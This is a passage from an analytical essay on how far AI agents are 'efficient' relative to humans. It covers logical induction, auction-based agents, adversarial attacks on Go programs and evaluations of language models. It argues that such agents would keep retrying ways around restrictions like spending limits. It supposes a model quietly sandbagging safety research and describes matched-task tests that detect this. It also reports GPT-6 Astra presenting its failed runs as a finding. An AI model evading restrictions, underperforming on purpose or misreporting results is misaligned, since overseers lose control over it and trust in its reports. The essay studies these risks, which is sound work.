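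Yudkowsky's *Advanced agent properties*, which lists worrying abilities, describes efficiency relative to human civilisation as sufficient "(though not necessary)" for an AI to use any tactic a human can think of. An AI might resist being switched off once it knows it has an off switch and can choose actions in many domains by their consequences. It could reach that point while still making many foreseeable mistakes. A commenter on Arbital's page observed that Yudkowsky often describes safety problems as hard because the agents are not yet efficient, especially at predicting human behaviour.

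Yudkowsky, who evidently wrote the reply to the objection, defends efficiency mainly as a useful concept. The concept provides a quick answer to forecasts like the plot of *Age of Ultron*, and it distinguishes superintelligences from companies, which Yudkowsky thinks people wrongly treat as an equal concern. These are good reasons to keep the concept, and they are compatible with the objection, since the concept can help people spot bad forecasts without marking the point at which AI becomes dangerous.

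Yudkowsky goes too far, though, when he adds that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain is irrelevant because it couldn't even play superhuman chess. The Arbital entry itself describes chess programs as far better than any human, but not so good that every apparent mistake must be a clever move. By that account, a program can beat every human player and still make a move that a grandmaster with hours to think could correctly identify as a mistake.

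## Two mathematical models with a market inside the reasoner

Designers could make up for an agent's lack of rival traders by building a market inside it. Two mathematical theories do this with programs that bet against the agent's beliefs in one theory and compete to choose its actions in the other. Both replace the human observer with a definite class of programs, such as all those that run within a given time, so mathematicians can prove that an agent is efficient relative to that class.

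### Beliefs as prices

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues wanted a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory can't do this, because it requires anyone who is sure of some axioms to be just as sure of everything that follows from them. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from basic arithmetic, so the theory requires a reasoner to be as certain of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner that hasn't computed the digit needs a different standard for assigning probabilities.

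Their standard treats each probability as a price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a statement a probability of 30 percent has to buy or sell any number of its shares at 30 cents. The reasoner publishes new prices every day, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. On day *n*, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

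A trader is a program that reads the prices so far and issues orders to buy and sell. It counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time it needs on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are unlimited. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the prover proves the statement on day 10. Until then, the trader has risked at most $4.50. After that, every share is worth $1 and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. A logical inductor is a set of daily prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

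Some statements are never proved or disproved, so the definition needs a way to value their shares. Garrabrant and colleagues work out a trader's best and worst cases across every way of labelling statements true or false that fits what the prover has found so far. Suppose the prover shows that "A or B" is true but can never settle either A or B. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. At least one of the two statements is true, so the shares are together worth at least $10, and the trader has made a profit even though none of them will ever pay out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid only on proofs would give the probability that a statement is provable rather than the probability that it is true.

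Now suppose that each day's statement is that some digit of π, too remote to compute in time, is a 7. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell a share every day, collecting 15 cents and paying out 10 cents on average. If it kept its stakes small enough to survive a run of 7s, its profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor's price must therefore settle at 10 cents, unless some efficient method can pick out digits that are more likely than others to be 7s. The price of each statement will go to $1 or zero once the reasoner computes the digit, but it will have been reasonable long before then.

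This comes close to epistemic efficiency. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if any efficient rule is used to select some of the statements, even a rule that uses their prices, the average price of the selected statements must match the fraction that turn out to be true in the long run, as long as the difference between the two converges. It doesn't always converge. For example, if one statement depends on whether a certain digit is even, the next 10 all depend on a second digit, the next 100 on a third and so on, then 50 percent is the right probability for each statement. But the fraction that are true will swing up and down forever, and a sensible reasoner will usually look badly biased.

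In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the paper, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) also give a counterpart of Samuelson's rule for futures prices. Over time, a logical inductor's probability for each new statement gets ever closer to the probability it expects to hold later. They note that this alone would allow a reasoner to expect its later beliefs to be wildly wrong if the errors balanced out, so they prove a separate result about trusting them.

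### Finding prices that nobody can exploit

The trading in a logical inductor is simulated. Each day, the algorithm works out what the traders would do at different prices and publishes prices at which they would have almost nothing to gain. One part of the algorithm scales down each trader's orders so that the trader can't lose more than a fixed budget. Another combines the traders into one big trader, adding more of them each day, and a third finds the prices.

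To do this, it looks for a price that a certain calculation leaves unchanged. The calculation adds to the price the number of shares the big trader would buy at that price, or subtracts the number it would sell, then rounds any result below 0 up to 0 and any result above 1 down to 1. Suppose the trader would buy 2 × (0.10 − price) shares of the statement about π. At 20 cents it would sell a fifth of a share, so the calculation would lower the price to 0. At 10 cents it would neither buy nor sell, so the price would stay at 10 cents. A price of $1 could also stay the same while the trader went on buying, but nobody can profit from a share bought for $1.

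When there are many statements, the big trader's orders for one may depend on the prices of the others. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices still exist if the orders change continuously with the prices. The algorithm finds, by searching, prices close enough to these that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, and so at most $1 in total.

The theory therefore allows only traders whose orders change continuously with price. Without this restriction, a trader could exploit a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. The statement's shares are a bargain below 50 cents and worthless at any other price, so a trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would win every time. A trader that switches gradually has to pass through a price at which it neither buys nor sells, and the logical inductor's price converges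 to 50 cents.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, prices must remain somewhat inaccurate, or nobody would pay for research. A logical inductor avoids this limit because the algorithm runs its traders whether or not they profit, and supplies all their computation. The amount of computation is enormous, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Theorists still use it as a reference point. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests that a program could use a logical inductor to estimate how likely another program is to cooperate before it can prove whether that program will.

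### From beliefs to choices

A logical inductor doesn't choose actions or decide which questions to think about. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, say that you can't add this by using its probabilities to calculate the expected utility of each option, because that relies on claims about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

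Oesterheld and colleagues use a choice between two options to illustrate the problem. The first pays 0.5 for certain. The second pays 1 if the agent's program takes the first option when faced with this choice, and otherwise pays nothing. An agent that takes the first option has apparently passed up 1, while an agent that takes the second gets nothing and has passed up 0.5. Neither choice satisfies the inequality for instrumental efficiency given earlier, because that inequality compares what the agent's choice pays with what the alternative would have paid. They avoid the problem by considering only the rewards the agent actually receives, and their agent learns to take the first option.

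The agent makes a choice in each of a long series of rounds and gets a reward between 0 and 1. Each time, it also estimates its reward in advance. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward for taking it. The theory works with any list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time or all programs of up to 8 megabytes. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

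1. It doesn't overestimate. Averaged over all rounds so far, its estimate minus its reward must end up no higher than zero in the long run.
2. It covers every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The total of reward minus promise over these tests must fall without limit.

Each condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always expects a reward of 0 never overestimates, and one that always expects 1 never meets a hypothesis that promises more. Meeting both is hard, because any hypothesis that reliably delivers the reward it promises pushes the agent's estimate up, and the agent then has to achieve the reward it expects.

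Following whichever hypothesis has earned the most wouldn't work as well. Suppose that in each round the agent is offered several numbers and receives the one it picks. One hypothesis recommends the largest number, and another recommends the smallest number above 0.5, or the largest if they are all below 0.5. If the agent tests the first hypothesis mostly in rounds where every number is small, the second will seem better. Promises solve this problem because the first hypothesis can promise exactly the largest number each time, and the agent compares the reward with that promise.

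### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round. In their example, the hypothesis in place *i* on the list gets 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*.

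Suppose that in round 10 the agent can take either a sure payment of 0.6 or a bet that pays 1 if a particular remote binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The first hypothesis on the list is cautious and recommends the sure payment. The second is bold and recommends the bet, promising 0.9. Their starting wealth is made up for the example.

| | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | 0.6 | 0.9 |
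| Wealth before | 2 | 0.65 |
| Bid | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Pays | 0 | 0.65 |
| Receives, if the digit is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allowance | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Wealth after | 2.1 | 0.025 |

The bold hypothesis wins the auction, but the digit is 0, so the hypothesis loses nearly everything. If the agent faces the same kind of choice in every later round, the cautious hypothesis wins the next 95 auctions, paying 0.6 and receiving 0.6 each time. By round 106 the bold hypothesis has accumulated enough allowance to win again. If it loses that bet too, its next chance comes at about round 1,160.

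The allowance keeps giving every hypothesis new chances, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but the chances become rarer. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowances, which come to about 24 over the first million rounds. The average overestimate is therefore at most about 0.00002 per round.

### A digit of π against a sure payment

The agent would know whether to bet if it could compute the remote digit, but if it can't, it should presumably treat the bet as worth 0.5. The two conditions lead to the same conclusion without assuming it.

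Let the sure payment be *x*, which may change from round to round. If a hypothesis recommends taking *x* and promises exactly *x*, the reward always equals the promise, so its total of reward minus promise never falls. The agent's estimate can therefore be below *x* in only a finite number of rounds. A second hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis will give an average reward of 0.5, which is more than the promise. The estimate must therefore eventually stay at 0.49 or above. The same argument works for 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

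So in the long run the agent must expect at least the larger of *x* and 0.5, and because it doesn't overestimate, it must earn at least that much on average. If *x* alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent must average 0.55. Always taking *x* would earn 0.45 on average, and always betting would earn 0.5. To earn 0.55, the agent must bet when *x* is 0.3 and take the sure payment when *x* is 0.6, except in a fraction of rounds that shrinks toward zero.

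Theorem 3 makes the first half of this argument general. Suppose that every round contains an option which pays at least L whenever the agent takes it, where L may vary, and that an efficient program can identify the option and calculate L. Then, in the long run,

average reward ≥ average L.

The program doesn't have to identify the best option or show why its option works. If a hypothesis recommends the option and promises L, the promise will always hold, and the rest of the argument is the same. Theorem 4 extends the result to options whose payoffs are unpredictable but have a known average.

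### What it takes to be efficient relative to a class

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes the main results of both theories as precise formulations of the efficient market hypothesis. Both theories replace the observer who can't foresee an error with a class of programs. Beliefs are efficient relative to a class of traders if no trader in it can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Choices are efficient relative to a class of hypotheses if every hypothesis that keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects also keeps overestimating the reward when the agent tests it.

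Theorem 2 shows that an agent can't be efficient in this sense relative to every program with as much computing power as itself. Suppose the agent ran within the same time limit as the hypotheses. One hypothesis could then compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis, which violates the second condition. (The proof assumes that the agent has at least two options and expects less than 1 in infinitely many rounds.) The agent therefore needs more computing power than the hypotheses it covers, but only slightly more. If the hypotheses run in time proportional to some function *g*, the agent can run in time proportional to *g* multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as we like.

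To apply this to a superintelligence and humans, we would need a class containing a program for every strategy that people could think of. More computing power alone wouldn't be enough. The programs in the class get only the information the agent gets, so the theory doesn't cover cases where a seller knows something about her house's foundations that the AI doesn't.

### What the guarantees mean for small gains

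Neither theory guarantees anything about a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we set all its prices to zero on day 23. Likewise, an agent can make any finite number of terrible choices and still meet the two conditions for choices.

The agent can also keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become rare. In the auction example, someone who knew the rules could predict that the agent would bet in round 106 and would know that the sure payment was worth 0.1 more. That bet is an error by the strict definition of instrumental efficiency, but the theory permits it and even requires the agent to keep running such tests.

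The agent cannot keep missing a gain that comes up in every round and stays the same size, however small it is. If an efficient program can show that some option always yields 0.001 more reward than the agent is getting, then by Theorem 3 the agent must eventually earn at least that much more on average. But if the extra reward is 1/*n* in round *n*, the agent can miss it every time. Its total loss would be about 14 over the first million rounds, while its average loss per round would approach zero.

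A logical inductor has less room for small errors, because traders can buy as many shares as they like. If a statement has already been proved and its price stays a billionth of a dollar too low, a trader can buy a billion shares a day and make a dollar a day without risk. The agent in the theory of choice makes one decision per round, so it cannot multiply a small gain.

How long the agent takes to find a steady gain depends on the allowance given to the hypothesis that would find it. Suppose the agent is earning 0.6 per round from the cautious hypothesis, and the 100th hypothesis on the list could earn 0.61. That hypothesis has to save 0.6 from its allowance before it can win an auction. With the allowance from the example, this takes a number of rounds more than 2,600 digits long. An allowance of 1/(√*n* × *i*²) also meets the theory's requirements and cuts the wait to about nine million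 rounds, though it lets the agent overestimate more in the meantime. With either allowance, the wait would be the same if the hypothesis could earn 0.9, because it would still need to save 0.6. In this auction, the agent overlooks the gain because it hasn't yet tried the hypothesis that would find it, not because the gain is small.

An agent can miss even a large, steady gain if the gain disappears whenever the agent tests for it. Suppose two such agents repeatedly play a game in which each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and its partner gets nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the agents can end up cooperating almost all the time. In rare rounds, one agent tests the hypotheses that recommend defecting, but the other agent defects in those same rounds, so the tests yield only 0.2. Either agent could gain 0.4 by defecting in an ordinary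 round, but it never tests defecting in those rounds. Theorem 3 doesn't apply because defecting doesn't reliably yield a higher reward when the agent tries it.

How often an AI has the opportunity to get around a restriction therefore matters more than how much it gains each time. Suppose a system keeps running into the same spending limit, and an efficient program can show that getting around it always adds 0.001 to the reward, after any penalties. A system that met the two conditions couldn't pass up that gain forever without finding something at least as good. If the system runs into the limit only once, the theory makes no prediction. The reward also doesn't account for the computing the system itself uses, and including that could change the answer.

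Under the second condition, the agent has to try to get around the restriction from time to time, however often it has failed, as long as it can make the attempt and expects a reward of less than 1. This is because one of the hypotheses always recommends the attempt and promises a reward of 1. Penalties make the attempts rarer but never end them. An agent that learns this way would be a poor choice wherever a single successful attempt would do serious harm.

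### Slow learning and later rewards

Both theories describe what happens in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor learns a pattern "in a timely manner", meaning that from some day onward its price for each new statement is about right on the day the statement first matters. They put no limit on how late that starting day can be. The agent of Oesterheld and colleagues also has to learn that a remote digit of π is worth 0.5, and it may bet foolishly for a long time before it does.

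The theory's agent also tries to maximise only the current round's reward. It would have no reason to defeat a restriction if doing so lowered its reward in this round and raised it in later ones. Real plans often accept an early loss for a later gain, so this is a serious gap in the theory as a model of a superintelligence.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe an auction that takes later rewards into account, based on designs that go back to John Holland's "bucket brigade" and Eric Baum's Hayek machine. The winner buys control of the situation from the previous winner, acts, collects any reward and then sells control to the next winner. A program can therefore profit from a move that earns nothing immediately if it leads to a situation that others will pay for. At equilibrium, each program does best by bidding the total value of the rewards that winning control will bring. The paper doesn't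 prove a counterpart of Theorem 3 for this auction.

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, tested a similar auction with language models. Their agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task, and each winner pays the previous one. When an agent runs out of money, the system replaces it with a revised version. Starting with agents that could write only short outputs, the system raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 15.9 to 57 percent in its best run and to 43.9 percent on average across runs. The same model working alone without those restrictions scored 51.9 percent. In a chip-design task, the auction did about 9 percent better than a single agent using the same model.

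A new agent in this system automatically bids slightly more than its competitors the first time it is eligible, so it gets at least one test. Oesterheld and colleagues' proof requires endless retesting, because a good hypothesis may fail its first test through bad luck. A system that removes bankrupt agents can lose a good strategy through the same bad luck, and nothing guarantees that a revised version will recover it.

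## How far existing AI systems have this property

Mathematicians can prove that an agent is efficient relative to a class of programs, but finding out whether an existing AI system is efficient relative to people requires checking whether people can improve on what it does. They can improve very little on the play of top chess programs. In 2022, people could improve on the play of the best Go programs, even though those programs could beat any human player. In late 2026, people can still improve on what the best language models do in much of ordinary office and research work.

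The test for this property is to show a person the AI's choice, let them change it, and see whether the changes improve the results by the AI's own standard. The person has to decide before knowing the outcome, because bad choices are easy to identify afterwards. An AI can fail this test even if it nearly always beats the person, since a program that wins 99 games out of 100 against someone might win even more if that person could change its moves.

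For estimates, we can write the test as

revised estimate = AI's estimate + *w* × (person's estimate − AI's estimate),

and look for the *w* that makes the revised estimates most accurate. Suppose we collect many questions on which an AI said 70 percent and a forecaster said 60 percent, and 68 percent of the events happened. The best *w* is then 0.2. The AI was much more accurate than the forecaster, but it wasn't efficient relative to her, because her answer told us which way to correct it. If the best *w* is zero on new questions too, her estimate adds nothing. A market price can take the place of the forecaster's estimate in the same formula.

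One commenter on Arbital's efficiency entry applied a rougher version of the test to Google Maps. The commenter thought that when a route from the app seems stupid, there is about a 40 percent chance that it really is. For an efficient agent, that chance should be close to zero.

### Chess with human help

When Yudkowsky wrote the Arbital entry, he thought a grandmaster with hours to think might still find a better move than a chess program. Correspondence chess tests this, because players have days for each move and the main international federation lets them consult programs. A player who can improve on the programs' choices should beat one who just copies them, but nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

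This suggests that human help rarely changes the result any more, although people may still sometimes find a better move. Chess is probably a draw if both sides play well, so a slightly better move will usually lead to the same draw. But a chess program's goal is the result, and by that standard a person can add very little.

### How an amateur-level player beat superhuman Go programs

Go programs also play far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a reliable way to beat KataGo, which was the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It searches ahead, using a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

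Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so it didn't learn to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker started with random play and faced stronger versions of KataGo as its own play improved.

The first attacker exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took only 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

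They repeated the training against the patched program, and the new attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. The attacker won 97 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

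Amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go, so it can't be winning by general skill. One member of the team, an expert player, studied its games and learned the trick without help from a computer. He then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

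### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the program's practice games from positions in which the trick was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training against the improved KataGo, it won 47 percent of games with a variation on the trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough defences. The first was KataGo's own programme of practice positions, which had continued to grow. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The table shows how newly trained attackers did with the ring trick against each version.

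| Version of KataGo | Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023 | Practice positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023 | More practice positions | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024 | More practice positions | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
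| Specially trained | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows in the table don't form a trend. The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched a lot. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier attacker almost every time. But the last attacker in the table needed only 26 percent as much computing as its target. Another attacker, which wasn't part of the nine rounds, used less than 5 percent as much computing as its target and won 81 percent of games at 512 visits.

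For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, to test whether the original design caused the weakness. The new program played at a professional level but was also vulnerable to the ring trick. They also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. An attacker could get it to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where the rules then stopped it from taking a stone back. That attacker won 91 percent of games at 512 visits.

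People can hardly tell the variations on the ring trick apart, and find them about equally easy to defend against. Someone who has learned the trick can therefore watch a game, see KataGo failing to defend its ring, and name a better move. Relative to that person, KataGo isn't instrumentally efficient at Go, even though it would beat them in an ordinary game.

Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is that KataGo trains by playing against itself. Its opponent therefore always shares its strength and blind spots, and does not exploit the mistake. Asking a hundred copies of an AI to review a plan has a similar problem, because the copies share blind spots.

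KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had used it before Wang and colleagues published their attack. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses earlier. An observer in 2021 could easily have concluded that no human would find a foreseeable mistake in KataGo's play. A system can seem efficient for years because nobody has looked for its mistakes in the right way, so a long record without known errors is weaker evidence of efficiency than it appears.

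It isn't clear how far this carries over to other systems. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually fragile. But Go should be one of the easier domains in which to build a program without such weaknesses, because each player has a limited set of moves and the program already trains against an opponent that is trying to win.

### Estimates that people can correct

KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning were wrong, as were its moves. In games that it lost to the ring trick, the estimate was typically above 99 percent for most of the game, and it often stayed high until one move before the capture. Anyone who recognised the trick could tell that the estimate was much too high.

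Language models make a similar mistake when they judge their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models on tasks that staff do at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The models preferred their own output to better work by people. If a model tends to overrate its own work, an observer knows to adjust its ratings downward. The bias also makes self-review less useful, since a model may keep its own draft over a better one.

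In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran a more precise test of whether models can predict the results of AI research, using 1,173 machine-learning experiments that people and AI models had proposed. They gave each model the description of an experiment, along with earlier experiments from the same project and their scores, and asked it to predict the new score. They measured each error relative to how much scores in that project usually changed from one experiment to the next.

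Guessing that the score wouldn't change gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because running the same experiment twice gives slightly different scores. The best models had closed about half of the gap between these two errors, which puts their error near 0.41. If the trend since 2024 continues, they will close 90 percent of the gap around October 2030.

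The remaining gap of about 0.2 shows that the models could do better in principle, but it doesn't show that a person could tell them how. To test that, researchers would need to collect people's predictions for the same experiments and see whether the formula should give them any weight.

### Research that beats the experts

Predicting results was a side experiment in *TasteVal*, which mainly measured how well AI models choose experiments. Each model worked on eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts did the same job with the same coding AI and the same limit of 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with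 the best expert on each problem.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as those experts, which means, roughly, that it could reach the same score with less than half the chip time. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but lies entirely above 1. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Human experts could still suggest useful improvements. The same experiment gives a slightly different score each time, so a small gain from a single run may be luck. The strongest experts first measured this variation and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check, though repeating experiments uses chip time and might not always have been worth it. The model also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment,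 so it rarely abandoned a bad idea halfway through.

The experts worked without AI help and the models worked without expert help, so the study doesn't measure how much better a model and an expert would do together, which the test of efficiency requires. It does show that a model can beat the best available expert at a whole job and still be worse than experts at part of it.

Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either; about 72 percent combined existing methods, 20 percent tuned a standard recipe and 8 percent modified a component. The models' lack of invention is therefore not a weakness relative to these experts, because an expert who also invents nothing can't suggest an invention that the models missed.

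The models also did worse when the goal was less clear, which matters because most real work has no scoring program. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told two models only what the solution was for. The two models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although with so few problems this could be chance.

### Office work and paid projects

People at Epoch AI judge such work by the standard they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same project from October 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that this round covered 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The best models, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

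In a task that required a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A colleague who saw the report could easily have suggested a better option, which was to raise the limit and rerun the experiment. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, while a human designer made a simple one.

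Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch has since partly automated that step. Efficiency seems likely to arrive one task at a time, so that people can no longer improve on an AI's work in one task but can still easily improve on it in another.

By November, Fable 5.2 met about 82 percent of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, but Hong found that neither met the full standard on any task. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so the 17-point difference on real tasks suggests that benchmarks are a poor guide to how much a person could add to their work. Some kinds of fault are predictable. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings, so a supervisor could tell them in advance to make a second attempt.

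The Remote Labor Index measures something similar for paid freelance work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare an AI's work with a paid professional's work on the same project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best AI when the index began. That figure is best read as an upper limit on how often the AI was efficient relative to these professionals. The professional's version was better on the remaining projects, and even where the AI did as well, a professional might have been able to improve the AI's version.

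### Easy questions and repeated tries

Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, thinks it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. But he says in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that these gaps no longer consist of simple errors or made-up facts. If he is right, people without expertise will find it increasingly hard to say what the AI should have done instead.

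Existing models still make simple errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to answer correctly on every repeated try and every close variant of a question, their average fell to 85.8 percent.

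About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with text. A person who can see the picture can correct such an answer at once, so the models aren't efficient at this kind of task relative to an ordinary person.

The exam is better evidence that these errors exist than of how common they are. Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so it overstates how often the errors happen in daily use.

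The same five models scored 100 percent when one success in several tries was enough. An AI that is too unreliable for a job that requires getting things right every time may still get past a restriction eventually, because it only needs to find a way around it once. If it has a 3 percent chance of finding a way on each independent try, it will succeed at least once in 100 tries about 95 percent of the time.

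### Telling inability from preference

All of these tests assume that we know what the AI is trying to achieve. But any single choice is best for some possible set of preferences. An AI that loses a game of Go might have wanted to lose. We need other evidence about its goals before we can call passing over an option a mistake.

There is good evidence that KataGo made a real mistake. Its training rewarded it for winning, and it put its chance of winning above 99 percent just before it lost, so it had misjudged the position. GPT-6 Astra's report on its failed experiment also looks like a real mistake, because the conclusion was wrong and nothing suggests that the model had a reason to mislead anyone.

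Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is harder to interpret. A Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office, with instructions to make a profit. When a customer offered it $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Anthropic suggested that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant such requests.

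The discounts might reflect a preference, since a shopkeeper who cares more about pleasing customers than about profit makes no mistake by cutting prices. But that preference can't explain the failure to sell the soft drinks, because the sale would have pleased the customer and made a profit of $85. Comparing several choices can rule out some preferences, even when we can learn almost nothing from one choice alone. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools ran the shop more profitably.

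*TasteVal* reports an ambiguous case. The limit on chip time didn't count the models' thinking, so they could think for as long as the overall time limit allowed. When Jaffe and Sherburn prevented Claude Opus 5.0 from sitting idle between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, although the result was uncertain enough that there may have been no improvement. If the gain is real, the model had been missing it. It may have failed to predict that more thinking would help, or its training may have given it a tendency to save computing that would make sense in other settings. The extra thinking raised the total cost by 53 percent, but the task didn't count that against the model.

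An open refusal is easier to classify. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated these results as missing data. Counting them as failures would have made the models look less capable than they were.

A model could also hold back without saying so. Suppose a model has ethical doubts about some safety research, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, and does worse work than it could. Someone who saw only that work could easily conclude that the model wasn't very good at this kind of research.

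The model's developers could test for this by giving it matched coding tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. Suppose it completes 40 percent of the tasks when the purpose is to make AI more capable, but only 30 percent when the purpose is safety research.

A simple formula helps to show how much the comparison tells us. Treat the score as

score = ability × effort,

where ability is the score the model would get if it tried its hardest, and effort runs from 0 to 1. If the matched tasks are equally difficult, ability is the same in both, so the model's effort on safety research is 30/40, or 75 percent, of its effort on the other tasks. But the comparison doesn't reveal its ability. If it is holding back a little on the other tasks too, it could score more than 40 percent. Matched tasks can expose a difference in effort, but they set only a minimum for ability.

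The same uncertainty applies when an AI doesn't bypass a restriction, since it may be unable to or may prefer not to. Designers can partly test this by setting up an equivalent barrier in an exercise where the AI has permission to break through. If it succeeds, inability doesn't explain why it stays behind the real barrier. If it fails, they learn less, because it may be holding back in the exercise too.

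The explanations lead to different predictions about more capable models. A restriction that works only because the AI can't defeat it may stop working when a more capable model arrives, whereas one that the AI prefers to respect could survive a large increase in ability if the preference survives too. Designers can't assume it will, because training can change preferences as well as skills.

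## Whether a very small gain is enough to act on

An AI that can find every gain might still not act on the tiny ones. The best-known argument that it would is about sunlight. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky uses a comparison to answer people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the rest of the Solar System has so much more to offer.

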